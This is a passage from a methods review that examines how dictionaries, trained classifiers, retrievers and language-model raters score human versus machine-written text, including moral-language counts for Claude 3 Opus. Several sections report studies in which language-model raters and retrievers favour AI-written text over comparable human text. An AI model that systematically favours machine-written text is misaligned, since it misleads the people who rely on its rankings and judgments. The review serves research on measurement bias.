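Six parties and three topics give only 18 data points, so a correlation has to be about 0.47 or higher to be significant, and a dictionary with a modest but real relationship to the human scores could fail. Machine translation may also have made the English dictionaries' scores less accurate. Still, the human scores passed the same test easily, though the foundation labels they seem to have shared probably helped.

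A much larger study found that the tools often disagree with one another. Stecker and Hopp applied six measures of moral foundations, including the three dictionaries, to 810 manifestos in English or English translation. MFD and MFD 2.0 scores were noticeably correlated, as expected from their shared vocabulary, but eMFD scores showed no relationship with either. They also tested whether a party's position on cultural issues predicted its use of moral language, and for the fairness foundation, some of the measures gave significant results in opposite directions.

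Both studies used only human-written texts, so they don't measure whether the dictionaries make more errors on model text. Their results do show that dictionary scores need checking against human labels even when all the texts come from one source. One alternative is a trained classifier such as Mformer, which takes context into account but has its own problems with machine-written text.

### Moral language in Claude 3 Opus's arguments

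Carrasco-Farre used arguments from an experiment at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Participants rated their agreement with a claim, read an argument for it, and rated their agreement again. The experiment covered 56 claims, including one that shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat. People wrote some of the arguments, and Claude 3 Opus wrote others using four prompts.

The model's arguments contained 12.09 moral words on average, 22% more than the 9.91 in the human arguments. The AFINN scores were almost the same, at 1.00 for the model and 0.98 for the humans. Carrasco-Farre concluded that the model used more moral language but did not differ in emotional content.

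The moral score is a total count, and the paper doesn't mention dividing it by length. The prompts asked Claude for about 250 words, but the paper doesn't report how long the human arguments were. If they averaged about 205 words, both sources would have used moral words at the same rate, and length alone would explain the gap. If they also averaged 250, the gap would reflect a difference in how often the two sources used moral words. The paper also reports that the model's arguments had a more diverse vocabulary, but its diversity index tends to rise with length too, so this result can't show whether length explains the gap.

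Carrasco-Farre's method of counting moral words is also unclear. The paper names the eMFD as its dictionary but reports whole-word counts in ten categories, one for each virtue and vice, whereas the eMFD's standard output is average weights. The method matters because the correlation between matches and length varied widely between dictionaries in the Reddit posts.

Length matters less for the sentiment result, because dividing two averages near zero by 205 or 250 leaves both near zero. But the AFINN result shows only that positive and negative words balanced out to a similar degree, so emotional intensity could still differ. The model used more words for both virtues and vices, and these could offset each other in the AFINN sum if virtue words score as positive and vice words as negative.

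Another problem with the significance tests is that each argument most likely appears three times in the data. The tests used participants' responses, 672 to model arguments and 522 to human ones, and several participants could read the same argument. Four prompts for each of 56 claims would give 224 model arguments, exactly a third of 672. All the counts of individual words that the paper quotes are also multiples of three.

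Repeating every text leaves the averages unchanged but makes them look more precise than they are. If each argument does appear three times, the confidence intervals should be about 1.7 times as wide (the square root of three). The interval for the overall difference in moral words would widen from 1.4–2.9 to about 0.9–3.5, which still excludes zero, but the differences for care, fairness, authority and sanctity virtues would no longer be significant. Some of the results for single words would also be based on very few uses. The paper lists "racism" as a characteristically human word because it appears nine times in the human data and three times in the model data, but without the repeats those counts would be three and one.

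Other differences between individual words are too large for length to explain. "Suffering" appears 111 times in the model data and nine times in the human data. There were more model responses, but Claude still used "suffering" nearly ten times as often per argument and "dignity" about five times as often, and its arguments were surely not that much longer than the human ones.

The study therefore supports the conclusion that Claude 3 Opus's arguments contained more moral words in total, and far more of certain abstract ones, than human arguments about the same claims. To find out whether they also used moral words at a higher rate, someone would have to count each argument once and divide its number of moral words by its length.

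## Trained classifiers applied to machine-written text

Because a trained classifier uses context, it can learn that a "joint account" has little to do with loyalty. But it learns only from its training examples, and a chatbot's answer may not resemble any of them. Nguyen and colleagues trained Mformer, their moral-foundations classifier, only on texts from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed.

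### How a classifier learns from labels

Nguyen and colleagues built Mformer from RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. RoBERTa splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a marker in front of them. Its twelve layers of processing turn the marker into a list of 768 numbers that summarizes the text. A small added network converts this summary into a probability that the text expresses a given moral foundation, such as fairness. During training, the software compares the probability with the human label and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. Nguyen and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the five foundations. Sentiment classifiers can work the same way, with labels such as positive and negative.

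Training reinforces any feature that goes along with the labels, whether or not it has anything to do with morality. In Mformer's data, the labels go along with the kind of text:

| | Tweets | News sentences | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 19.3 | 28.0 | 41.7 |
| Labelled as loyalty | 31.1% | 24.4% | 11.1% |
| Labelled as sanctity | 22.3% | 19.9% | 9.8% |

Tweets carry the loyalty label almost three times as often as Reddit comments. This may be because many of the tweets are about protest movements and elections. The labelling rule may also contribute. A text counted as expressing a foundation if any annotator said so, which makes positive labels more common when more people read each text. Whatever the cause, a classifier can reduce its training error by giving higher loyalty scores to anything that looks like a tweet. If Mformer does this, comparing human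 tweets with model-written paragraphs would make people look more concerned with loyalty than they are.

Nguyen and colleagues use the AUC to measure how well Mformer ranks texts with a foundation above texts without it. On held-out texts from the same three sources, the AUC was 0.83 to 0.85. On four outside datasets, it ranged from 0.95 for authority in short descriptions of bad behaviour to 0.65 for one foundation in the Moral Integrity Corpus. That corpus comes closest to machine-written text because it contains moral rules derived from chatbots' replies to Reddit questions. But Mformer scored the rules, such as "It's wrong to fight in an unjust war", not the replies. The researchers suspect that inconsistent labels explain the low figures.

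A classifier with a high AUC on model texts can still produce a false gap between human and model texts. Suppose it scores every model text 0.15 higher than a human text with the same moral content. The order of the model texts doesn't change, so neither does their AUC, but their average rises by 0.15 and more of them pass a cut-off of 0.5. To detect the shift, researchers have to compare scores for human and model texts that people judge to have the same moral content.

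The choice of cut-off also affects the comparison. In one analysis of Reddit posts, Nguyen and colleagues treated the highest-scoring 20% as containing a moral foundation. If a researcher did this separately for human and model texts, 20% of each corpus would count as moral by definition, hiding any real gap. Using the same cut-off score for both corpora avoids that problem but doesn't remove any shift that the classifier itself introduces.

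### Answers much longer than the training texts

Mformer's training texts average 27 tokens, or about 20 words, while a chatbot's answer often runs to several hundred words. RoBERTa can process at most 512 tokens at once, roughly 380 English words, so researchers usually truncate longer texts or split them into pieces.

Truncation normally keeps the beginning of a text. If a human comment has 100 words and a model answer has 600, the classifier scores the whole comment but less than two-thirds of the answer. If the answer opens with sympathy and ends with a blunt recommendation, its score would mostly reflect the sympathy. Length can also be a problem for texts under the limit. An answer of 400 tokens fits, but it is about 15 times as long as the average training text, and good results on tweets are little evidence that the classifier can handle text that long.

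Splitting a text gives the classifier pieces closer to the length it was trained on, but the researcher then has to combine the scores. The table shows three invented texts. A score above 0.5 counts as moral.

| Text | Scores of the pieces | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comment with a moral point | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model answer with the same point and seven practical pieces | 0.80, then 0.10 seven times | 0.19 | 0.80 |
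| Model answer with no moral point and one false alarm | 0.60, then 0.10 seven times | 0.16 | 0.60 |

Averaging the pieces' scores nearly hides the moral point among the practical advice, and the two model answers look almost the same. If the maximum is used instead, a single false positive is enough to make an answer count as moral. The maximum also tends to be higher for the source that writes more, because longer texts have more chances of producing a high score, much as they have more chances of at least one dictionary match. If the pieces' scores are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the highest of five averages 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of ten averages 1.5.

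The choice between the mean and the maximum resembles the choice between rates and counts of dictionary words. The mean reflects how much of a text is moral, and the maximum reflects whether it makes a moral point at all. Reporting both at least shows whether the direction of the gap between human and model text depends on which measure is used.

Splitting text into sentences also removes the context that shows whether a moral sentence expresses the author's own view. Mformer's lowest AUCs on its own test data, 0.71 to 0.75, were for sentences from news articles. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low scores to the labels, because annotators highlighted passages in whole articles and the researchers later divided them into sentences. Still, sentences split from a model's answer are more like those news sentences than like complete tweets.

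### Stance and two-sided answers

A stance classifier predicts a text's position on a target, such as a carbon tax, usually as favour, against or neither. Stance is different from sentiment. For example, "I'm thrilled they scrapped the carbon tax" is positive in tone but against the tax. Stance also depends on the target, since the same sentence could be in favour of a rival policy.

The label "neither" can cover texts that are off topic, texts that describe the policy without judging it, and texts that weigh both sides and decline to choose. Grouping these together may matter little for partisan tweets, but it matters more for chatbots, which often answer a political question by listing arguments on both sides and then saying that the answer depends on one's priorities.

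A classifier trained on few answers that discuss both sides may rely on words that usually signal one side. "Emissions" might suggest support and "household bills" opposition. An answer that contains both terms could then be labelled according to which side gets more space. If the arguments in favour come first and the software cuts off the end of the answer, the classifier may receive only those arguments.

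Suppose that 80 of 100 model answers are two-sided, 12 are in favour and 8 are against. The classifier labels the one-sided answers correctly but labels 60% of the two-sided ones as in favour and 40% as against. Its totals are 60 in favour and 40 against, so the measured margin is 20 points instead of 4, and the results omit the model's most common response, which was to decline to choose.

Even if a classifier scores each answer in pieces, an answer with half its pieces in favour of a tax and half against it averages out to neutral, and so does a purely technical description of the tax. Researchers who want to tell the two apart need a separate label for two-sided texts and training examples of such texts from both humans and models.

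### Essay scorers trained on human writing

A direct test of a value classifier would have people label the sentiment, moral content or stance of human and model texts, then compare the classifier's errors on the two sets. Nguyen and colleagues didn't do this for Mformer, so the size of any false difference it would produce between human and model texts is unknown. The experiment in which Bevilacqua and colleagues got opposite results from BERT and XGBoost is an early and fairly close parallel, since both scorers were trained only on human essays.

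The researchers used 15,437 human essays by American school students and learners of English. ChatGPT wrote 3,023 more on the same 68 prompts, about half with GPT-3.5 and half with GPT-4. The prompts covered six genres, including persuasive essays, letters and stories. The table omits one of the seven scorers, whose results the paper doesn't plot. The source gap in the table is for the GPT-3.5 essays. The correlations show how well each type of scorer reproduced human grades on human essays.

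| Type of scorer | Correlation with grades, school students | Correlation with grades, English learners | Source with higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (BERT, RoBERTa) | 0.76–0.77 | 0.52 | ChatGPT, by 10–15% |
| Older neural networks (CNN, GRU) | 0.72–0.74 | 0.12–0.13 | Human, by 26–32% |
| Feature-based (SVR, XGBoost) | 0.66–0.71 | 0.17–0.32 | Human, by 10–15% |

Transformers, the kind of network that includes both RoBERTa and today's chatbots, were the most accurate scorers of human essays. Their accuracy on the ChatGPT essays is unknown because the researchers never had people grade those essays. The transformers may have recognized good writing that the other scorers missed, or they may have overrated the essays. The older scorers' low marks are also hard to interpret, especially since these scorers barely tracked human grades for the English learners.

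Essay length also complicates the result. Charts of the unadjusted scores for the school-student prompts show the scorers, including the older ones, typically rating ChatGPT's essays above the grades experts gave the students. The advantage for human essays appears in the full analysis, which combines both groups of prompts and adjusts for length. ChatGPT tended to write more, so the adjustment would lower its scores relative to the human ones. Whether human or ChatGPT essays score higher may therefore depend on the adjustment as well as the scorer. The adjustment also applies the same length effect to every scorer. If BERT's scores rise more with length than XGBoost's do, some of the difference between them could still be due to length.

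The score gap between human and ChatGPT essays also depended on genre. Averaged over the scorers, human essays scored 7 to 17 points higher out of 100 on arguments, commentary, letters and suggestions. The two sources scored about the same on stories, and ChatGPT scored nearly 10 points higher on questions about a set text. A classifier's behaviour on one kind of writing is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

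Bevilacqua and colleagues suggest that BERT and RoBERTa may favour ChatGPT's text because all three models learned from some of the same material, such as Wikipedia and large collections of books. Their evidence is mixed. BERT gave some weight to names like "bronte" that appeared only in the ChatGPT essays, and so not in the essays it was trained on. But when a word appeared in both human and ChatGPT essays, BERT almost always gave it more weight in the human ones. A word's weight also doesn't show whether the word raised or lowered the score.

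### Blind human scores for model essays

*Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) includes the kind of human scores that Bevilacqua and colleagues lacked. The researchers, from the testing organization ETS and the University of Pittsburgh, had ten language models write 2,000 essays for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Professional GRE raters scored the essays from 0 to 6 without knowing that models had written any of them. The researchers also scored the essays with e-rater, the program that the GRE uses alongside its human raters.

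E-rater gave a higher average than the raters for all ten models. These are five of them:

| Model | Blind raters | E-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Llama 1 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

The differences vary enough to change the ranking. The raters scored Gemini higher than GPT-4o, but e-rater reversed that order. A fixed deduction for machine authorship couldn't correct this, because it would lower both scores equally.

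Zhong and colleagues explain that e-rater measures features such as grammatical errors, word length and the number and length of an essay's sections. These features are good indicators of quality in human essays, but a model can write almost flawless sentences with little substance. Sentiment and moral classifiers could have the same weakness if they rely on features that indicate what the classifiers are meant to measure in human writing but are common in all model writing.

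The published scores cover only the model essays, so the study doesn't measure a source gap. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work in which e-rater agreed well with people on human essays. If that holds for these prompts, e-rater would overstate the quality of most models' essays relative to human ones by about 0.3 to 0.8 points. Inflated scores are also hard to attribute to transformers in particular, because e-rater relies on measured features, as XGBoost did in the earlier experiment, and still scored model essays higher than human raters did.

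### Perplexity and document retrieval

Essays by different writers differ in content as well as style, so it is hard to tell from them why a scorer reacts to machine text. Studies of document retrieval have an advantage because researchers can have a model rewrite a human document and compare the scores of two texts that say nearly the same thing.

Many search systems use a neural retriever, which converts the query and each document into lists of numbers and calculates a relevance score from them. Researchers often build retrievers by fine-tuning BERT or RoBERTa (training them further) on queries paired with passages that people marked as relevant. MS MARCO is a large and popular collection of such pairs. Several studies have found that these retrievers often rank a language model's rewrite of a passage above the human original, a tendency known as source bias.

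One proposed cause is perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the language model gives each token. If every token has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, and if every token has a probability of one in fifty, it is 50. Model text usually has low perplexity because models tend to choose likely words.

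In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025; not the group behind the therapy study) had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. Higher temperatures produced rewrites with higher perplexity, and the retriever ANCE gave those rewrites lower relevance scores. The correlation between perplexity and relevance score was stronger than −0.8 in all three datasets. All the texts came from the same model, so human versus machine authorship can't explain the trend. But temperature changes which words the model uses, so a feature of the wording other than perplexity could be responsible.

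The researchers then used a two-stage regression to estimate the effect of perplexity itself. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity from its source, and the second predicts its relevance score from that predicted perplexity. With only two sources, the standard version of this method reduces to one division:

estimated effect = (average relevance of rewrites − average relevance of originals) ÷ (average perplexity of rewrites − average perplexity of originals)

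Suppose the rewrites have an average relevance of 0.65 and a perplexity of 20, while the originals have 0.60 and 30. The estimated effect of perplexity on relevance is 0.05 ÷ −10, or −0.005 per unit. The estimate would be the same if the rewrites scored higher only because they were more formal. The method assumes that source affects relevance through perplexity alone, so it can't test whether formality or some other feature matters instead.

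Of the 18 estimates across six retrievers and three datasets, 16 were negative and 10 were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues call the effect relatively weak but note that a small advantage is enough to change a ranking.

They also tried to correct the bias by subtracting the estimated effect of perplexity from each relevance score. They measured bias as the difference in ranking quality between human and model documents, as a percentage of their average, with negative values favouring model text. On the dataset used for the estimate, the correction changed BERT's bias from −24 to +6. On a collection of scientific papers, it changed ANCE's bias from −2 to +26, so a nearly even ranking came to favour human text strongly. A correction for value classifiers could overshoot in the same way if researchers estimate it on one kind of text and apply it to another.

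### Evidence that training creates the bias

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, noticed that earlier studies had tested retrievers only after fine-tuning, often on MS MARCO. They tested four retrievers before and after different kinds of fine-tuning, using human passages and Llama 2 rewrites from SciFact (a dataset of scientific claims) and Natural Questions. The results for Contriever show how much training mattered. They use the same measure as Wang and colleagues, but count only the top result.

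| Contriever's fine-tuning | SciFact | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| Human passages from the same dataset | −16.5 | +96.4 |
| Model rewrites of those passages | −57.1 | −49.7 |

Contriever favoured human text before fine-tuning and model text after training on MS MARCO. The last two rows give the clearest evidence, because their training passages have nearly the same content and differ mainly in who wrote them. Training on the rewrites instead of the human passages moved the ranking towards model text for all four retrievers and both datasets.

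Fine-tuning on MS MARCO moved the top result towards human text in three of the eight comparisons, although the paper describes a consistent shift in rankings towards model text. Some of the fine-tuned retrievers also performed very badly. One put the relevant human passage first for only 3.0% of the 300 SciFact queries (about 9) and the relevant rewrite first for 6.7% (about 20), so its bias of −76 is based on very few results.

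Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity explanation by checking, for pairs of passages, whether the passage with lower perplexity got the higher relevance score. If perplexity drives the bias, this should happen well over half the time. It happened about half the time or less, and only 42% of the time for Contriever on SciFact.

The test may not be decisive. To measure the retriever's own perplexity, Xion and Nejdl attached BERT's original word-predicting component to the fine-tuned network. If fine-tuning had made the two parts incompatible, the perplexity figures would be noisy and agreement would fall towards 50%. But the mathematical argument in *Perplexity-Trap* assumes that the two parts remain compatible after fine-tuning. If that assumption fails, both the test and the theory it was meant to test are weaker.

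### How relevance labels can teach surface features

In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in which perplexity matters less. They tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets and compared the shares of human and model text in the top five results. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured model text on every dataset, though not always by a statistically significant margin. The other eight gave mixed results.

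Fine-tuning SimCSE, one of those eight, on MS MARCO switched it from favouring human text on 13 of the 14 datasets to favouring model text on 13, with no preference on the other. Contriever's results were less uniform. On one dataset, it went from strongly favouring model text to being almost neutral after fine-tuning.

The proposed explanation is that retrievers learn to favor model rewrites from the relevance labels in their training data. In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant have lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest of the collection. Model rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to associate these features with relevance will therefore give rewrites higher scores, even if its training data contains no model-written passages.

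Perplexity and vocabulary are only examples of such features, and on their own they explain very little. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between perplexity and relevance score was between −0.02 and −0.03, so perplexity accounts for at most about a thousandth of the variation in scores. The rest of the argument relies on the retrievers' internal representations of passages. When a model rewrites a passage, the passage's representation shifts, on average, in a similar direction to the average difference between relevant and irrelevant passages.

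Huang and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the irrelevant passages used to train a retriever. One version used passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries, so surface features were less useful for telling them apart from the relevant ones. The average preference for model text was then 0.023, compared with 0.109 when the irrelevant passages came from a search of the whole collection, on a scale where 1 means that all the top results are model-written. The less biased retriever was also less accurate, so the change may have affected more than surface features. The researchers conclude that relevance labels plausibly contribute to source bias but may not be its only cause.

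Retrievers that match words directly don't seem to consistently favour either human or model text. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that they favour human documents when people write the queries and model documents when a model rephrases the queries. A value classifier based on word counts could likewise favour whichever source uses the vocabulary of its training texts.

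### What carries over to value classifiers

The retrieval studies disagree about perplexity, but the two from 2026 both point to training data as a cause of source bias. Value classifiers also learn from labelled examples, so they could acquire similar biases. Before using one, a researcher can check whether the training texts labelled as moral differ from the others in length, formality or perplexity, and whether model texts differ from human texts in the same features. The classifier may score model text too high on moral content if the two differences go in the same direction, and too low if they go in opposite directions.

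A small scoring effect can matter more when ranking documents than when comparing average scores. If two documents are otherwise equal, a relevance advantage of 0.01 can put a model's rewrite above the original every time. The same 0.01 would hardly matter in a comparison of average moral scores if the true gap were 0.10.

Some corrections are also riskier when researchers are measuring values. Huang and colleagues removed from each passage's representation the part that lay along the average difference between rewrites and originals. This removed about 90% of the average bias on five datasets for the retriever ANCE, but only a third to a half for the other four retrievers. The method makes sense when each rewrite has the same content as its original. If a researcher calculated the difference from unrelated human and model answers, and the model's answers really were more positive, the correction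 would remove some of that positivity along with the style. The calculation therefore needs pairs of texts that people have confirmed express the same values.

Adding model-written texts to the training data can help or harm a classifier, depending on their labels. Suppose a researcher has few examples of sanctity and asks a chatbot to write more. If nearly all the model-written texts in the training set carry the sanctity label, the classifier can learn to treat machine style as a sign of sanctity. To prevent this, the researcher also needs enough model-written examples without sanctity to make the label about as common in the model-written texts as in the human ones.

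## Language models as raters of human and machine text

A language-model rater works from a prompt, so it needs no labelled training set of its own and avoids the problem of unbalanced training examples. But it adds a new problem, because the rater may be the same model that wrote half the texts, or one closely related to it. Most experiments on these raters concern the quality of essays, research papers or advertisements, so they are only indirect evidence about measuring values.

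### Scoring one text and comparing two

A scoring prompt contains instructions, a scale and one text. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three current models to rate the writing in a document from 0 to 10 and return only the number. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same text can get different scores on different runs. Popov therefore collected 152 scores for every version of each document. The scores also cluster on a few values, with 3.5, 4.5 and 5.8 making up 76% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers. An average bias of 0.1 points in such a rater mostly means it gives 4.5 instead of 3.5 slightly more often, not that every score rises by 0.1.

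Given a comparison prompt, a model reads two texts and chooses one. The result doesn't depend on how a particular model uses a rating scale, but it doesn't show how far apart the texts are, and it can depend on their order. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), models chose between pairs of products, and Llama 3.1 picked the first one 73% of the time.

The researchers showed each pair in both orders. This stops the order from favouring either source, but it can still hide part of a rater's preference. Suppose a rater automatically picks the first text in 80% of comparisons and picks the model-written text in 90% of the rest. Over both orders, it picks the model-written text 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% of the time, so its strong preference looks weak.

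### Telling bias from better writing

A rater that gives model text higher scores may be right, because the model text may be better. To show bias, researchers need a benchmark. One option is to have people rate the same texts without knowing who wrote them:

bias towards model text = (rater's average for model text − rater's average for human text) − (readers' average for model text − readers' average for human text)

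When a language model chooses between a human text and a model text, its bias toward model text is the rate at which it chooses the model text minus the rate at which readers who don't know the sources do. This calculation treats the readers' choices as correct. If readers also give polished sentences more credit than they deserve, the subtraction cancels the error they share with the language model and underestimates its bias.

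The other option is a controlled edit, in which a researcher changes the style of a text but not its content, and the rater scores both versions. If style has nothing to do with the construct, the two scores should be equal. This method needs no human ratings, but someone has to check that the edit didn't change the content.

### Products, abstracts and films

Laurito and colleagues collected 109 product descriptions from a shopping site, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film summaries, all written by people, and had models write alternatives. Models then compared human and model versions in pairs and recommended a product, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy. As a benchmark, research assistants chose between the same kinds of pairs without knowing the source.

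| Items | Writer of the model text | Models choosing model text | People choosing model text | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| Abstracts | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| Abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 |

The models chose GPT-4's film summaries 70% of the time, but people also chose them more often than not, so the 70% is weaker evidence of bias than it would seem alone. The evidence of bias is much stronger for products, where people preferred the human descriptions and the models clearly didn't.

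One possible reason for the product result is that GPT-4's advertisements were more enthusiastic and people discounted the enthusiasm. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft of the study, reports that removing the instruction to make the description attractive hardly changed how often GPT-4 chose its own descriptions (88% of the time with the instruction and 87% without it).

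The human benchmark is weak, though. Only 13 research assistants took part, about six for each kind of item, and they could state no preference, while the prompts pressed the models to choose. In the draft, the assistants chose GPT-4's abstracts 167 times, the human abstracts 88 times and neither 24 times. The draft reports this as 60% for GPT-4, but leaving out the undecided answers, as the researchers did for the models, gives 65%. If the published figures use the same method, they overstate the difference for abstracts and films by a few points, which matters when the difference is only 12 or 17 points. A correction of that size would hardly affect the result for products.

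### Simulated peer review

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used both benchmarks. The study took 100 human papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and used a system built on DeepSeek models to write papers on the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1 then filled the roles of reviewers and editor and scored every paper from 1 to 10. On a separate set of human papers, its scores correlated at 0.50 with those of the real reviewers.

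The model-written papers averaged 6.21 and the human papers 5.94. When papers on the same keywords were paired, the model's paper scored higher in 66% of pairs and the human paper in 26%. With an acceptance threshold of 6, the simulated conference accepted 78% of the model papers and 49% of the human ones. The writing system had predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, so it is hard to believe that its papers deserved the higher acceptance rate. Li and colleagues report the same pattern with GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 as reviewers.

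For the human benchmark, annotators compared the 15 pairs with the largest score differences, in which the model papers averaged 0.8 points more. They judged the human paper better in 56.7% of cases and the model paper better in 33.3%. Fifteen pairs are too few to show that people prefer the human papers in general. Choosing the most extreme pairs also makes annotators more likely to disagree with the scores, because large differences in a noisy score are partly due to chance. A random sample of pairs would give a fairer estimate of the bias.

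The controlled edit doesn't depend on those annotators. Li and colleagues had a model rephrase human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping their content. After the model polished 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This 0.25-point rise is nearly as large as the average 0.28-point gap between model and human papers, although the polished papers started from a lower average. Polishing may also have made some papers easier to follow, which a reviewer could reasonably reward. Having people score the polished versions blind would show how much of the rise they agree with.

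The researchers also looked for features that could explain the preference. The model papers were shorter than the human ones, so a preference for longer text can't be the reason. The model papers also had a higher proportion of distinct words (43% compared with 26%), but some of that difference may be because they were shorter.

### Physics essays with lower marks for AI text

Raters don't always favour model text. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mark short essays on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Five experienced human markers had already graded the essays without knowing who wrote them, giving the human essays an average of 66.2 out of 100 and the AI essays 66.4.

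The AI markers gave the AI essays lower marks than the human essays under nearly all conditions. Without guidance, the five models' average was 5.4 marks further from the human marks on AI essays than on human essays. Because the models marked almost everything too low, with an overall average of about 52, this difference is probably close to the extra amount they took off AI essays. The formula above would then give a bias towards model text of about −5 or −6 marks.

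The human markers barely agreed about which essays were better. The average correlation between two markers was 0.054, and the reliability of a single marker was 0.035 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging five markers raises the reliability only to about 0.15. The human markers gave human and AI essays equal marks on average, which could mean that the two groups were equally good, or that the markers gave most essays a mark in the sixties whatever their quality. In the second case, the AI markers might have detected a real weakness in the AI essays. The study is still good evidence against the assumption that every rater favors model text.

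A rater can match the average marks people give without recognizing which essays are better. When Yeadon and colleagues added graded example essays to the prompt, the models learned roughly what marks people give. Their average mark rose to 64.0, and their combined error fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2. But their ranking of the essays still had almost no relationship to the human ranking.

### What a human total rewards

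Even when human readers agree on an essay's total score, that score may depend heavily on what the scoring scheme counts. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three university students of Korean language and literature scored 30 Korean essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points. School students wrote six of the essays, and four language models wrote the other 24 but did no scoring.

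The model essays averaged 71.79 points and the student essays 53.44, a gap of 18.35. These criteria contributed most to the gap or reduced it most:

| Criterion | Model average minus student average |
|---|---|
| Spelling and other written norms | +4.72 |
| Register suited to the genre | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraphs | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction | +2.15 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | −1.18 |
| Creativity of content | −3.06 |

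Written norms and register account for 44.7% of the gap. Every reader gave every model essay full marks for written norms, and nearly all the model essays got full marks for register. With the same readers and essays, the gap would have been smaller if the scheme had given fewer points to these criteria and more to creativity. Expression is worth half the points in this scheme but only 10 of 45 in the official Korean framework that the readers adapted.

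The readers agreed well on the total, with a reliability of 0.82 for their average score. Reliability was only 0.41 for creativity of content and 0.23 for natural phrasing, two of the criteria on which students did better. Agreement on the total is therefore weak evidence that the readers could measure the qualities in which human writing might be better.

This comparison wasn't blind either. The readers had helped write the scoring scheme after learning which essays in an earlier set came from models, and they guessed the source of each new essay while scoring it. With only six student essays, the exact size of the gap also means little outside this sample. Reporting each component separately would also help studies of values, because a total for "moral language" could hide opposite differences in care and loyalty.

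### Changing style while keeping content

For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer with grammar errors, in informal language and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 graded every version from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalize grammar, style or informal language.

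| Change to the essay | Points lost with Llama 3.3 | Points lost with Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The instruction didn't remove the penalties. Llama took around two points off nearly every essay written in informal language, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 points. In mathematics and programming, most differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that raters fall back on style when a question has no clearly correct answer.

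No human graded the altered essays, so some of the penalty could reflect lost precision. It is harder to turn a formal argument into slang without weakening its claims than to do the same to "subtract 5 from both sides". But if most of the penalty is a reaction to style, it would matter a good deal for comparisons of human and model text. Forum comments are often informal and sometimes written by non-native speakers, while chatbot answers are usually formal and grammatical. A rater that penalizes informal or non-native writing would score the chatbot higher even if both made the same points.

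A rater can also be fairly insensitive to style and length. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a scoring system from their own company, Acuity Insights. Students read about a workplace or classroom problem and explain what they would do. GPT-5 models check the answer for specific behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, and a regression fitted to human ratings converts the results into a score from 1 to 5.

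The researchers added text to 545 answers and scored them again:

| Version | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 | 3.11 |
| With a sentence naming the skill tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| With a restatement of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 |
| With a stock phrase about being respectful | 66 | 3.28 |
| With a second copy of the whole answer | 107 | 2.82 |

Empty padding had no effect, even when it made answers 77% longer, and repeating the answer lowered the score. Walsh and Ivan contrast this with an earlier system based on a trained transformer, which scored duplicated text an average of 0.93 points higher on a scale from 1 to 6. The stock phrase raised the score a little. Model text often contains such phrases, so they could raise its score even when it contains little about the problem.

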